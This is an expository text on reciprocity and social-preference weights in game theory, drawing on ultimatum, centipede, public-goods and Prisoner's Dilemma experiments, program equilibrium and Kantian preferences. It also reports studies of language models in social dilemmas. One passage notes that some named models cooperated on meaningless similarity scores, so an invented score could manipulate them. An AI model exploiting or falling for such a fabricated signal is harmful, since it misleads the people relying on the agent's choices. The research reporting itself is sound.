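An agent with a fixed weight treats someone who has just cheated it the same as someone who has just done it a favour. A reciprocal agent responds to how others behave or what they intend, so its weight has to change. Selfish agents may also return favours to keep a profitable relationship going, even with no weight on others' payoffs. A population in which some people have positive fixed weights and others have negative ones might still produce behaviour that looks like reciprocity. Economists have tested this idea mainly with the ultimatum game.

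### Who rejects an offer?

In the ultimatum game, neither the proposer nor the responder gets anything if the responder rejects the proposed division. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. Real proposers are more generous. According to Sobel, more than half of the offers in typical experiments are between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and offers below 20 per cent are rare. Responders reject some offers, most often small ones.

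Let the sum be 1 and the offer y. A responder with weight −s values accepting at y − s(1 − y) and rejecting at 0, so it accepts if

y ≥ s/(1 + s)

A responder with s = 0.25 rejects anything below a fifth of the sum, and one with s = 0.5 rejects anything below a third. Even with s close to 1, a responder accepts half. If the weight is zero or positive, accepting any positive offer is worth more than the 0 from rejecting it, so an altruist accepts even the smallest one.

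Negative weights can explain why people reject offers in ultimatum games, but not why some people pay into the common fund in public goods games. A selfish or spiteful person would contribute nothing, so explaining those contributions requires positive weights. Levine tried to reconcile the two findings by assuming that weights vary from person to person and that their distribution is the same in every game.

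### The same people in two roles

Levine used ultimatum games that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. Subjects played ten rounds with changing partners, and he took only the last round, by which time they had had a chance to learn. He scaled the sum to $10 and grouped the 130 demands into three sizes:

| Proposer's demand | Share of proposers | Responders who accepted |
|---|---|---|
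| $5 | 28% | 100% |
| $6 | 52% | 82% |
| $7 | 20% | 65% |

Proposers and responders come from the same population, so one set of weights has to explain both columns. More spiteful people should demand more as proposers and reject more as responders. Levine therefore divides the population into an altruistic group of 28 per cent, a middle group of 52 per cent and a spiteful group of 20 per cent. He treats the acceptance rate for a $6 demand as 80 per cent, so that exactly the spiteful group rejects it.

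When the proposer demands $7, the 65 per cent who accept must be all the altruists and part of the middle group, about 37 of its 52 percentage points. People in the middle group have the same weight α but choose differently, so they must be indifferent between accepting $3 and rejecting it. This means 3 + 7α = 0, so α = −3/7, or about −0.43.

Now put the same people in the role of proposer. With a weight of −0.43, they value the two larger demands as follows:

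Demanding $6: 0.8 × (6 − 0.43 × 4) = 3.43

Demanding $7: 0.65 × (7 − 0.43 × 3) = 3.71

The middle group should demand $7, but it demanded $6. A spiteful proposer enjoys leaving the responder with less, and minds a rejection less because the responder also loses. A proposer facing these responders needs a weight between −0.2 and −0.11 to prefer $6 to both $5 and $7. The middle group thus behaves like mildly spiteful people when proposing and like much more spiteful people when responding to a demand of $7. Levine tried several other distributions of fixed weights, and none solved the problem.

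### A weight that depends on the other person's character

Levine's solution is to let the weight depend on both people. Each person i has a fixed disposition aᵢ, and the weight that i puts on j's payoff is

(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ)

where aⱼ is what i believes j's disposition to be. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the other person's disposition matters. At λ = 0 the weight is fixed. At any higher value, people are kinder to those they think are kind. They don't need an idea of what a fair offer would be, because they care only about what sort of person they are dealing with, and an offer matters as evidence of that.

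The ultimatum data require λ to be between about 0.22 and 0.58. Levine chose 0.45, from the middle of the range, with dispositions of −0.9, −0.22 and 0.29 for the three groups. These numbers imply the following weights:

| | Towards a spiteful person | Towards someone in the middle group | Towards an altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spiteful (20%)** | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 |
| **Middle group (52%)** | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
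| **Altruistic (28%)** | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

A proposer who demands $7 shows that they are spiteful, so a responder in the middle group gives them the required weight of −0.43. A proposer in the middle group who demands $6 expects only altruists and others in the middle group to accept. The proposer's average weight on those people is about −0.16, which is in the range that makes $6 the best demand.

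Adding a parameter after a model has failed will usually improve the fit, so Levine checked the estimates against other games. In the centipede game, two players take turns, and whoever has the move can either take 80 per cent of a pot, leaving the other player 20, or pass, which doubles the pot. At the fourth and last move, the second player can take $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass and receive $1.60 while the other receives $6.40. If both players were selfish, the second would take the pot at the last move, and the first, reasoning backwards from that, would take it at the first move. Only 8 per cent of first players did so, and 18 per cent of the second players who reached the last move passed.

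Levine used the last move to estimate the altruists' disposition, because the ultimatum data provide little information about it. In his model only altruists pass at the third move, so a second player who reaches the last move knows that the first is an altruist. An altruistic second player's weight therefore equals its own disposition, a, and it is indifferent if 3.20 + 0.80a = 1.60 + 6.40a, which gives a = 0.29. This left no free parameters to fit the earlier moves. People's choices in those moves cost them an average of 1.5 cents per game compared with the best choices under his model. If they had all been selfish, the same choices would have cost them 14.5 cents.

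The estimates also fit an experiment by Mark Isaac and James Walker in which people divided tokens between themselves and a common pool. The table gives the disposition that a person would need in order to contribute, calculated from Levine's formula:

| Return to each member per token | Group size | Disposition needed | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 1.22 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.47 | 7% |
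| 0.75 | 4 | 0.26 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.15 | 24% |

With a disposition of 0.29, the altruistic 28 per cent should contribute in the last two rows and nobody should in the first two, which is close to what happened. (Levine's published cut-offs are about 0.09 lower, apparently because they omit a term of his formula. Restoring it doesn't change who should contribute.) But the model fits only the totals. Most contributors gave only some of their tokens, whereas a linear formula predicts that they would give all or none.

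The model also has to explain why people so often look selfish in markets. In another of Roth's experiments, nine buyers bid for an item worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller, and by the seventh round the price had reached $9.95 or $10. If one buyer bids less, another buyer gets the item instead, so the total gain is still $10. Every dollar a buyer gets is therefore a dollar less for the seller and the other buyers. A buyer who puts weight α on the others' payoffs values that dollar at 1 − α, which is positive for any weight below 1, so the buyer makes the same bids as a selfish one. Selfish behaviour in a market like this is therefore not evidence of selfish weights.

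### Spite without provocation

In Levine's estimates, 72 per cent of people have a negative disposition. By his formula, someone in the middle group would pay about 22 cents to make an average stranger lose a dollar, and someone in the spiteful group would pay about 69 cents. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, puts these figures a little higher and finds them not believable. He points out that law enforcement is limited, so such a population should commit massive amounts of vandalism.

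Laboratory evidence supports him. In one of Charness and Rabin's games, 73 per cent of subjects gave up 100 units so that another person would gain 400. This requires a weight of at least 0.25, but even Levine's altruists have a weight of only 0.13 towards an average stranger. Levine's estimates also imply that about seven of 36 people should have preferred nothing for either person to 200 for themselves and 800 for another, but all 36 chose the 200 and 800.

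Assuming a fixed weight makes the difficulty worse. Rotemberg cites an estimate by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Klaus Zauner, who fitted a constant weight to American ultimatum games and got −0.54. A weight of −0.54 explains why responders reject offers below about 35 per cent, but it also implies that an ordinary person would pay up to 54 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar.

Levine was aware of the problem. His model predicts that at least 20 per cent of people will harm someone who has done nothing to them if it costs them little, and he suggested testing this by giving responders the same choices without a proposer. He also cited a four-player game by John Van Huyck and colleagues. Players could be spiteful but could not react to one another, and hardly anyone was spiteful. He took this as a sign that some people retaliate against what others do, and not only against the character those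 actions reveal.

Rotemberg proposes that most people are mildly altruistic until someone shows less altruism than they consider acceptable. They then become angry and enjoy harming that person. Showing more altruism than required has much less effect. The weight people place on another person's welfare would therefore stay slightly positive for most strangers but drop sharply after an insulting offer, so people could reject such an offer without being generally inclined to vandalism.

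But Rotemberg's model has to explain the proposers differently. With Levine's acceptance rates, a demand of $5 earns $5 on average, a demand of $6 earns $4.80 and a demand of $7 earns $4.55. People who demand more than half therefore earn less on average than they would by demanding half. Levine attributes these high demands to spite and Rotemberg to a taste for gambling, though Rotemberg admits that the evidence for such a taste is mixed.

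### Offers the proposer did not make

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested whether responders care about more than the division they are offered. The researchers kept one offer the same and varied the other offers available to the proposer. Responders' rejection rates for that offer differed systematically depending on those alternatives.

Sobel illustrates the finding with two versions of the game. In one, the proposer can keep either 80 or 20 out of 100. In the other, the proposer can also divide the sum equally. Responders are more likely to reject an offer that gives the proposer 80 when an equal division was available.

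No rule based on final payoffs alone can explain this. In both versions, the responder can accept 20 and leave the proposer with 80, or reject the offer and leave both with nothing. If the responder's utility depends only on these numbers, each responder must choose the same way in both versions, so the rejection rate in a large population must also be the same. This argument applies to fixed weights, to Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, and to any other formula that takes only the two payoffs as inputs.

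Sobel argues that exact indifference is an implausible explanation for responders accepting an offer in one version and rejecting it in the other. Under the usual formulas, a responder who is indifferent at 80 and 20 would definitely accept 79 and 21, so the effect of the alternatives should disappear after a tiny change in the offer.

Levine's model can accommodate the result, because a responder's weight depends on its beliefs about the proposer. A proposer who keeps 80 out of 100 is probably spiteful if an equal division was available, but may be quite ordinary if the only alternative was to keep 20. A responder accepts 20 only if its weight on the proposer's payoff is at least −0.25. A responder in the middle group would therefore reject the offer from a spiteful proposer, where its weight is −0.43, and accept it from an ordinary one, where its weight is −0.22.

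Experiments on kindness have produced similar results. Sobel describes a study by James Cox in which people could send part of $10 to a partner, who received three times the amount sent and could return some of it. In another treatment, the experimenter imposed the same transfers. Partners returned more when the sender had chosen the transfer, especially if it was large. In a study by Gary Charness and Ernan Haruvy, people playing workers put in more effort for higher wages if the firm had set the wage, but hardly did so if the experimenter had set it or drawn it from a bingo cage.

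Sobel's example is a long-serving executive who sabotages his company's files after his boss dismisses him. A negative weight on the boss's payoff would explain why he makes the effort, but not why he waited until she had fired him. If he waited because he was afraid of losing his job, he should do just as much damage after resigning voluntarily. He should do less damage if he is retaliating and thinks his boss had no choice but to fire him.

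### What would make the weight constant?

The formula u₁ + αu₂ can be correct in every situation even if α is not the same in every situation. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, show which assumptions lead to the formula. They consider two agents and suppose that, for any given game and any given strategy of agent 2, agent 1 can rank its own strategies, including randomised ones. They then assume the following:

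1. **Expected utility.** Agent 1 evaluates gambles over its own payoff by their expected value, measured in u₁.
2. **Continuity.** Very small changes in strategy do not suddenly reverse a strict preference.
3. **Independence.** If agent 1 prefers strategy A to strategy B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some strategy C to the same gamble between B and C.
4. **Self-interest.** If A and B give agent 2 the same expected payoff, agent 1 prefers whichever gives agent 1 more.

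Self-interest implies that agent 1 is indifferent between two strategies if both agents' expected payoffs are the same under each. Only these two payoffs, u₁ and u₂, therefore matter to agent 1's ranking of strategies. Independence implies that agent 1 trades them off at a constant rate. A theorem that John Harsanyi developed for judging the welfare of a society then shows that the ranking can be represented by a weighted sum, k₁u₁ + k₂u₂. Self-interest also implies that k₁ can be taken as positive, and dividing by it gives u₁ + au₂, where a = k₂/k₁.

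For example, suppose that agent 2's strategy is given and agent 1 is indifferent between a strategy that gives 4 to itself and 0 to agent 2, and one that gives 2 and 4. The weight on agent 2's payoff must be 0.5, because agent 1 gives up 2 for every 4 that agent 2 gains. Agent 1 must also be indifferent between these strategies and one that gives 3 and 2 for certain, since those are the average payoffs from a coin toss between the first two. An inequity-averse agent that judges fairness after the toss could prefer the certain outcome, because its payoffs differ by only 1. The axioms therefore rule out the concerns for equality that the previous section described, but they allow reciprocity.

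The axioms allow agent 1's weight to vary with the game and agent 2's strategy because they take both as given and don't compare agent 1's rankings across situations. For example, agent 1 may have a weight of 0.5 when agent 2 cooperates and −2 when agent 2 defects, or different weights on the same opponent in two different games.

A constant weight requires an added assumption that connects the situations. It is enough to assume that agent 1's ranking of two strategies depends only on how much they differ in each agent's payoff, whatever the game or the opposing strategy. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's responders violated this assumption. Accepting the offer added 20 to the responder's payoff and 80 to the proposer's whatever else the proposer could have offered, but the alternatives affected how many responders accepted.

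Segal and Sobel (2008), in *A characterization of intrinsic reciprocity*, add a different assumption: agent 1 can rank agent 2's strategies by niceness, and nicer treatment strengthens agent 1's preference for options that benefit agent 2. The weight can then be chosen to rise when agent 2's behaviour becomes nicer. If agent 1 considers all of agent 2's strategies equally nice, the weight stays the same throughout that game, though it could differ in another.

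This result leaves open what counts as nice. Segal and Sobel discuss judging agent 2's strategy by the best payoff it makes available to agent 1, or by the worst payoff it could leave agent 1 with. Suppose one strategy lets agent 1 choose between payoffs of 10 and 0, and another lets it choose between 6 and 5. The first strategy is nicer if judged by the best payoff, and the second is nicer if judged by the worst. Using the worst payoff would make sense if agent 2 wanted to protect an opponent who might not understand the game.

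The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent's behaviour will reveal its weight. When an agent has only two actions, its choice usually gives only an upper or lower limit on the weight. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 has a weight below −0.25 at that moment, but the rejection doesn't show how far below.

### Beliefs about intentions

In 1993, Matthew Rabin published a specific rule for the weight an agent places on another's payoff. As Rotemberg describes it, an agent is kind to the extent that it gives the other more than an equitable payoff, which is the average of the highest and lowest payoffs it could have given while acting efficiently. Each agent then maximises its own payoff plus the product of its own kindness and the kindness it expects from the other. Because agent 1's kindness rises by one unit for every unit it gives agent 2, its weight on agent 2's payoff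 equals the kindness it expects from agent 2.

Suppose both agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 expect cooperation. Agent 2 can give agent 1 a payoff of 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so the equitable payoff is the midpoint, 1.5. By cooperating, agent 2 gives 1.5 more than that, so agent 1's weight is 1.5, which is above the 2/3 an agent needs to cooperate with a cooperator. If both agents expect defection instead, agent 2 can give agent 1 a payoff of 5 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so the equitable payoff is 3. By defecting, agent 2 gives 2 less than that, so agent 1's weight is −2 and it defects.

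No fixed weight produces this behaviour in this game. With a fixed weight between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, and outside that range it ignores what it expects the other agent to do. (In the simplified rule above, doubling all the payoffs also doubles the weight. Rabin's full formula normalises kindness, so at high enough stakes agents put their own payoffs first.)

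*A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) explains why kindness must depend on beliefs. Suppose agent 1 can stop a game, which leaves agent 2 with a payoff of 1, or continue and let agent 2 move. If agent 1 expects agent 2's move to give agent 2 a payoff of 2, continuing is kind. If it expects that move to leave agent 2 with less than 1, continuing is unkind. If agent 1 had no option to stop, continuing would be neither. To judge agent 1's kindness, agent 2 therefore has to form a belief about what agent 1 believed. Standard game theory attaches utilities to outcomes, so Rabin had to use psychological game theory, an extension in which utilities can also depend on beliefs.

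Rabin's theory treats agents as if they chose their entire plans at the start. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where agent 2 moves after seeing agent 1's move, this allows an odd equilibrium in which agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 plans to cooperate even if agent 1 defects. Agent 2 never has to carry out that last part of the plan. But if agent 1 did defect, agent 2 would have good reason to consider agent 1 unkind, and a reciprocal agent would then have no reason to cooperate. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore require agents to revise their beliefs about each other's kindness after every move and to choose the best action given those beliefs. In the experiments they cite, people almost never cooperated after a defection.

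Outcomes may matter as well as intentions. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) make kindness depend on both how fair the outcome is and whether the other agent intended it. Sobel notes that their model includes a parameter for how much an agent cares about the outcome alone. A responder with a high value of this parameter will resent a small offer even if the proposer had no alternative.

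### More equilibria and harder estimation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two agents who follow Rabin's rule may both cooperate or both defect, and the rule doesn't determine which. The new equilibria can also be worse than any equilibrium between selfish agents. Sobel's example uses the payoffs from the earlier game, where the agents prefer different meeting places (2 and 1 at A, 1 and 2 at B, and nothing if they fail to meet). Suppose each agent has a weight of 0.8 when it expects them to meet and −0.8 when it expects them not to.

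If the agents expect to meet at either place, they do. But suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to go to B even though agent 2 knows that agent 1 will be at A. Agent 1 regards this as nasty and values joining agent 2 at 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so it stays at A. Agent 2 reasons in the same way and stays at B. With a fixed weight of 0.8, they would never stay apart in this way. With a fixed weight of −0.8, staying apart in this way is the only outcome in which neither agent would change its choice. With reciprocity, it is one of three such outcomes, and the agents' expectations determine which one occurs.

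Predictions can also depend on why an agent is uncertain about another. In an example from Sobel's joint work with Uzi Segal, a plumber will come either in the morning or in the afternoon. A homeowner gets 10 for staying home during the right half of the day, nothing for the wrong half, and 7 for staying home all day. The plumber gets 10 if they meet. If each half is equally likely, waiting all day is worth 7 to the homeowner and 10 to the plumber, while guessing is worth an average of 5 to each. A selfish homeowner waits all day. A homeowner who thinks the plumber is deliberately being unpredictable may put a weight below −0.4 on the plumber's payoff, and would then rather guess because guessing lowers that payoff. But if some plumbers always come in the morning and others always come in the afternoon, the homeowner has no reason to be angry and waits. The probabilities are the same in both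 cases, and standard game theory would treat them alike.

Sobel points out that a theory makes few definite predictions if it lets the weight vary freely with context, so a theory needs some restriction on it. Economists have proposed several competing formulas for the weight, but these can require extreme values. Rotemberg notes that Falk and Fischbacher's model, like a similar one by David Dickinson, can explain equal offers in the ultimatum game only if agents care exclusively about reciprocity and ignore their own payoffs.

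Estimating the weight is difficult because different combinations of preferences can lead to the same choices. Someone who rejects 2 out of 10 may have had a weight below −0.25 all along, or may have acquired one on hearing the offer. To distinguish these cases, Sobel suggests first observing a person's choices when nobody else has a move, which show how they value the payoffs themselves, and then observing the same person's choices in games. Even this is harder if the players don't know each other's preferences, because a person who behaves differently in the game may be responding to an intention or, as in Levine's model, may have learned what kind of person the other player is.

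## When do agents cooperate or punish without caring about each other?

A reciprocal agent cares about the other agent's payoff at least sometimes. Agents can also cooperate, or harm each other at a loss to themselves, without caring about each other's payoffs. They may expect to meet again, be able to read each other's code, or follow a rule about what everyone should do. An observer can still fit a social-preference weight to their behaviour, but it may predict their behaviour wrongly when the situation changes.

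### Repeated encounters

Suppose two selfish agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. The weight of the next round relative to this one is again δ, which can stand for patience or for the probability that there will be a next round.

An agent that keeps cooperating receives R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects receives T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good if

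R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 1/2. At δ = 0.6, for example, cooperating is worth 7.5 in total and defecting is worth 6.5. The threat is credible between selfish agents.

An observer who sees the agents cooperate but ignores the repetition will conclude that each has a weight of at least 2/3, the minimum needed to cooperate with a cooperator in a single round. Agents with that weight would also cooperate with a stranger they will never meet again, and would keep cooperating with a partner that defects, which requires a weight of only 1/4. These agents would instead defect against the stranger, and would never again cooperate with a partner that defected.

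Agents that cooperate more aren't necessarily more altruistic. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) analyzes grim trigger between altruists, and one of its examples has exactly double the payoffs used here. A small positive weight makes cooperation easier to sustain, because the required δ is (2 − 3α)/(4 − α), which falls from 0.5 at α = 0 to 0.33 at α = 1/4. When α is between 1/4 and 2/3, grim trigger fails however patient the agents are, because they are too altruistic to carry out the threat and not altruistic enough to cooperate without it. At δ = 0.6, two selfish agents can therefore sustain cooperation with grim trigger while two agents with a weight of 0.5 can't, though a different punishment might work.

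Language models show a similar contrast between single and repeated games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. When the models played only once, all but the oldest defected almost every time. They cooperated much more when they played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round. Their average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation. The reasons they gave for cooperating mostly concerned their own payoff.

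The Prisoner's Dilemma in this experiment had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so selfish agents can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues also tried chances of 70 and 90 per cent and found that the models cooperated about as much. This is consistent with the theory, because both values and the original one are above the threshold. A chance of 30 per cent would have been a better test.

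They also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earn the most. This lowered the average in the single games from 0.07 to 0.02 and raised the average in the repeated games to 0.99. Selection on an agent's own payoff can thus produce a population that looks strongly altruistic, provided the agents keep meeting.

### Programs that read each other

Selfish agents can cooperate in a single encounter if each can see how the other will decide. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two programmers who each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a text that another program can read. Each programmer could submit the following:

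*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Suppose both programmers submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each programmer receives 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, so the programmer who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing program alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

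Neither programmer cares about the other, and the programs contain no social-preference weight. An observer who sees the programs cooperate and assigns each a weight of 2/3 or more will expect them to cooperate with any opponent. But each program defects against any opponent that isn't an exact copy of itself, even one that always cooperates.

Programs of this sort can also support unequal bargains. Tennenholtz proves that selfish programmers can reach any outcome in which each gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to, which is 1 in this game. Suppose both submit the same program, which always cooperates when playing for programmer 1, cooperates half the time when playing for programmer 2, and defects if the other program differs. Programmer 1 then receives 1.5 on average and programmer 2 receives 4. To explain this with fixed weights, an observer would have to give the exploited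 agent a weight of at least 0.43 and the agent exploiting it a weight of exactly 2/3, the only value that makes it indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator.

The copy-only program is fragile, since one extra space in an opponent's text means it is no longer an exact copy. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, doubts that equilibria based on such programs would arise in practice and proposes a more robust program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, and so treat two opponents the same if they act the same.

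For example, a program might cooperate outright 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise run the other program and copy its move. When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of nested runs. The chain ends when one run cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, such a program defects 95 per cent of the time. As with reciprocity, no fixed weight can reproduce this pattern in this game.

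### Agents that know they are similar

Agents can rarely read each other's code in full. Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) show in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that selfish designers can get their agents to cooperate even if the agents see only one number, which measures how differently the two make decisions.

In the main example, an agent that defects gains 1, and an agent that cooperates gives the other 3. Each designer chooses a threshold for their agent. The agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is no larger than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and each receives 3.

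Suppose designer 1 lowers her threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so her agent cooperates only when the noise is below 0.8, and defects 20 per cent of the time. The other agent still has a threshold of 1 but also sees the gap, so it now defects 10 per cent of the time. Designer 1 gains 0.2 from her own agent's defections and loses 0.3 from the other's. Her payoff falls to 2.9, so she does better to keep the threshold at 1.

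The same preferences support other outcomes. If both thresholds are 0.5, each agent cooperates half the time, and again neither designer gains by changing her agent's threshold. If both are zero or lower, the agents always defect. All six designers are equally selfish, but an observer would infer a different weight from each of the three pairs.

Similarity does restrict unequal bargains. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in games like this one, where each action has a separate effect on each agent's payoff, the best equilibrium gives both sides the same payoff if the measure of difference meets certain conditions. One condition is that an agent never looks more similar to another agent than to its own copy. The proof uses the fact that a designer who gets the worse deal could submit a copy of the other's agent.

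They also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way, in a more complex game where mutual cooperation gives each network a payoff of −1 and mutual defection gives −5. In all 26 runs where networks took turns maximising their own payoff against each other, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against its own copy and against random opponents. Partial cooperation emerged in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff across all 28 was −2.77. The networks needed this initial training because cooperating with similar opponents benefits a network only if the opponent already does the same.

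In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, with full cooperation starting between 60 and 80 per cent. One model defected at every score. The payoffs were the same throughout, so a fixed weight that predicts cooperation at high scores wrongly predicts it at low scores too. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned their own payoff but seldom the two players' total.

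Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the score supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Two other models mostly ignored these meaningless scores, but still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Someone could therefore exploit these models by inventing a score.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate because its opponent is similar. Under causal decision theory, an agent should ignore the similarity, since its choice doesn't cause the other's. Under evidential decision theory, it may treat its choice as evidence of what the other will do. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking what a designer should submit. A designer's choice affects what the other agent sees, so the two theories need not disagree about that choice.

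### Kantian preferences

A Kantian agent asks what would happen if the other agent did the same thing, whether or not it expects this. Alger and Weibull write the preference as follows, where u(x, y) is the agent's payoff if it does x and the other does y:

V = (1 − κ)u(x, y) + κu(x, x)

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if everyone did it. The other agent's payoff doesn't appear in the formula. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that such preferences are evolutionarily stable if agents can't see each other's preferences. The stable value of κ depends on how strongly agents tend to meet their own kind. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned a language model on these preferences.

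A coordination game distinguishes this preference from altruism. Two agents each receive 2 if they meet at A, 1 if they meet at B, and 0 if they go to different places. Suppose agent 1 knows that agent 2 will go to B.

| Agent 1's preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 1 | B |
| Altruistic, weight α | 0 | 1 + α | B |
| Kantian, degree κ | 2κ | 1 | A if κ is above 1/2 |

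An altruist goes to B whatever its weight, because going to A would leave both agents with nothing. A Kantian with κ = 0.7 goes to A anyway, and both get nothing. It values A at 1.4 because the best outcome would be for both to go there. A fixed weight can explain this choice only if it is below −1, which would make the agent extremely spiteful. But the same agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, even against a defector.

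If both agents have κ above 1/2, they can't get stuck at B, because each would rather go to A. The rescue robots discussed earlier, which received 10 at the better site and 6 at the worse one, would need κ above 0.6. Alger and Weibull conclude that morality, unlike altruism, can remove a bad equilibrium from a coordination game. But a lone Kantian does harm if its partner keeps going to B. In repeated games, Kantian preferences can also weaken the threat of punishment, much as altruism does.

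In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperator, a Kantian values cooperating at R and defecting at (1 − κ)T + κP, so it prefers to cooperate if κ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). An altruist needs a weight of at least (T − R)/(R − S). Alger and Weibull point out that the altruist cares about the loss it would inflict on the cooperator, which depends on S, while the Kantian cares about P, the payoff it would receive if both defected.

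Changing S, the payoff to a deserted cooperator, would therefore distinguish altruists from Kantians. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −1, an altruist needs a weight of 1/4 to cooperate with a cooperator, and a Kantian needs κ of 1/3. If S rises from −1 to 0, the altruist's threshold rises to 1/3 and the Kantian's stays the same. An agent with α = 0.3 would then stop cooperating with a cooperator, and one with κ = 0.35 would continue.

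### Deterrence or spite?

Punishment raises the same problem with a negative weight. Suppose two agents have been cooperating in the repeated game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and then agent 2 defects. Before the next round, agent 1 can give up some of its own payoff to reduce agent 2's by 3. If agent 2 notices the punishment, both return to cooperating. Otherwise, both defect from then on.

A selfish agent 1 gets nothing from the harm itself, but it gains 2 in every later round if cooperation resumes, since it receives 3 instead of 1. At δ = 0.8 this is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) = 8. An agent with s = 0.5 values the harm itself at 1.5. It values renewed cooperation at only half as much as the selfish agent does, because it dislikes what agent 2 gains. The most that each would pay to punish is:

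| Situation | Selfish | Spiteful, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Game likely to continue (δ = 0.8) | 8 | 5.5 |
| Last round | 0 | 1.5 |
| Game continues, but agent 2 can't notice | 0 | 1.5 |
| Game continues, and the harm is 6 instead of 3 | 8 | 7 |

If an agent must give up 1 to punish, both agents punish in the first row, so nobody could tell them apart. Raising that amount would mislead an observer, because the selfish agent is willing to give up more. If it gave up 2 to inflict a loss of 3, the observer would infer that s is at least 2/3 and would wrongly expect the agent to harm strangers and refuse profitable trades.

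The other rows suggest better tests. In the last round, or when the offender can't notice the harm, a selfish agent has no reason to give up payoff to punish. In the fourth row, the extra harm has no deterrent value, so the selfish agent gives up the same amount as before, while the spiteful agent gives up more because the same sacrifice now does more harm. Comparing these situations separates the value an agent places on the harm itself from the value it places on the harm's future effects, even when the agent has both motives.

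Each test has weaknesses. An agent may not believe that a round is the last, or may expect other agents to hear about what it does. Its designer may also have committed it to a fixed rule of punishing offenders, because a threat works better if the agent can't reconsider it. Such an agent would punish in the last round even if it placed no value on the harm. Offering the agent a chance to harm someone innocent, at the same loss to itself, can help identify general spite. A generally spiteful agent will take the chance, but an agent that follows a rule about offenders or seeks revenge will not, so this test can't distinguish revenge from a rule.

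Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor test of spite, because an agent has to give something up to reveal spite and it loses nothing by defecting. When Tewolde and colleagues gave the models a new partner every round and showed them that partner's history, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. These defections may not be retaliation, because a selfish model that doesn't value its reputation would defect against any partner.

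Macé and colleagues suggest examining an AI system's reasoning when it punishes, as well as its behaviour. But a 2019 review they cite suggests that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they take revenge, and may take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

### When a weight is still a good summary

One might reply that a weight needn't describe an agent's motives, as long as it predicts what the agent does. In some settings it does this very well. Kundu and colleagues describe similarity by the probability b that the other agent will make the same change of action. An agent that expects this compares R with (1 − b)T + bP, which has the same form as the condition for repeated play and for Kantian preferences. These are the lowest values at which an agent chooses to cooperate with a cooperator, or can be kept cooperating by grim trigger:

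| Cause of cooperation | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 4, 3, 1, −1 | Giving up c so that the other gains b′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (α) | 2/3 | 1/4 | c/b′ |
| Repeated play (δ) | 1/2 | 1/3 | c/b′ |
| Similarity (b) | 1/2 | 1/3 | c/b′ |
| Kantian preference (κ) | 1/2 | 1/3 | c/b′ |

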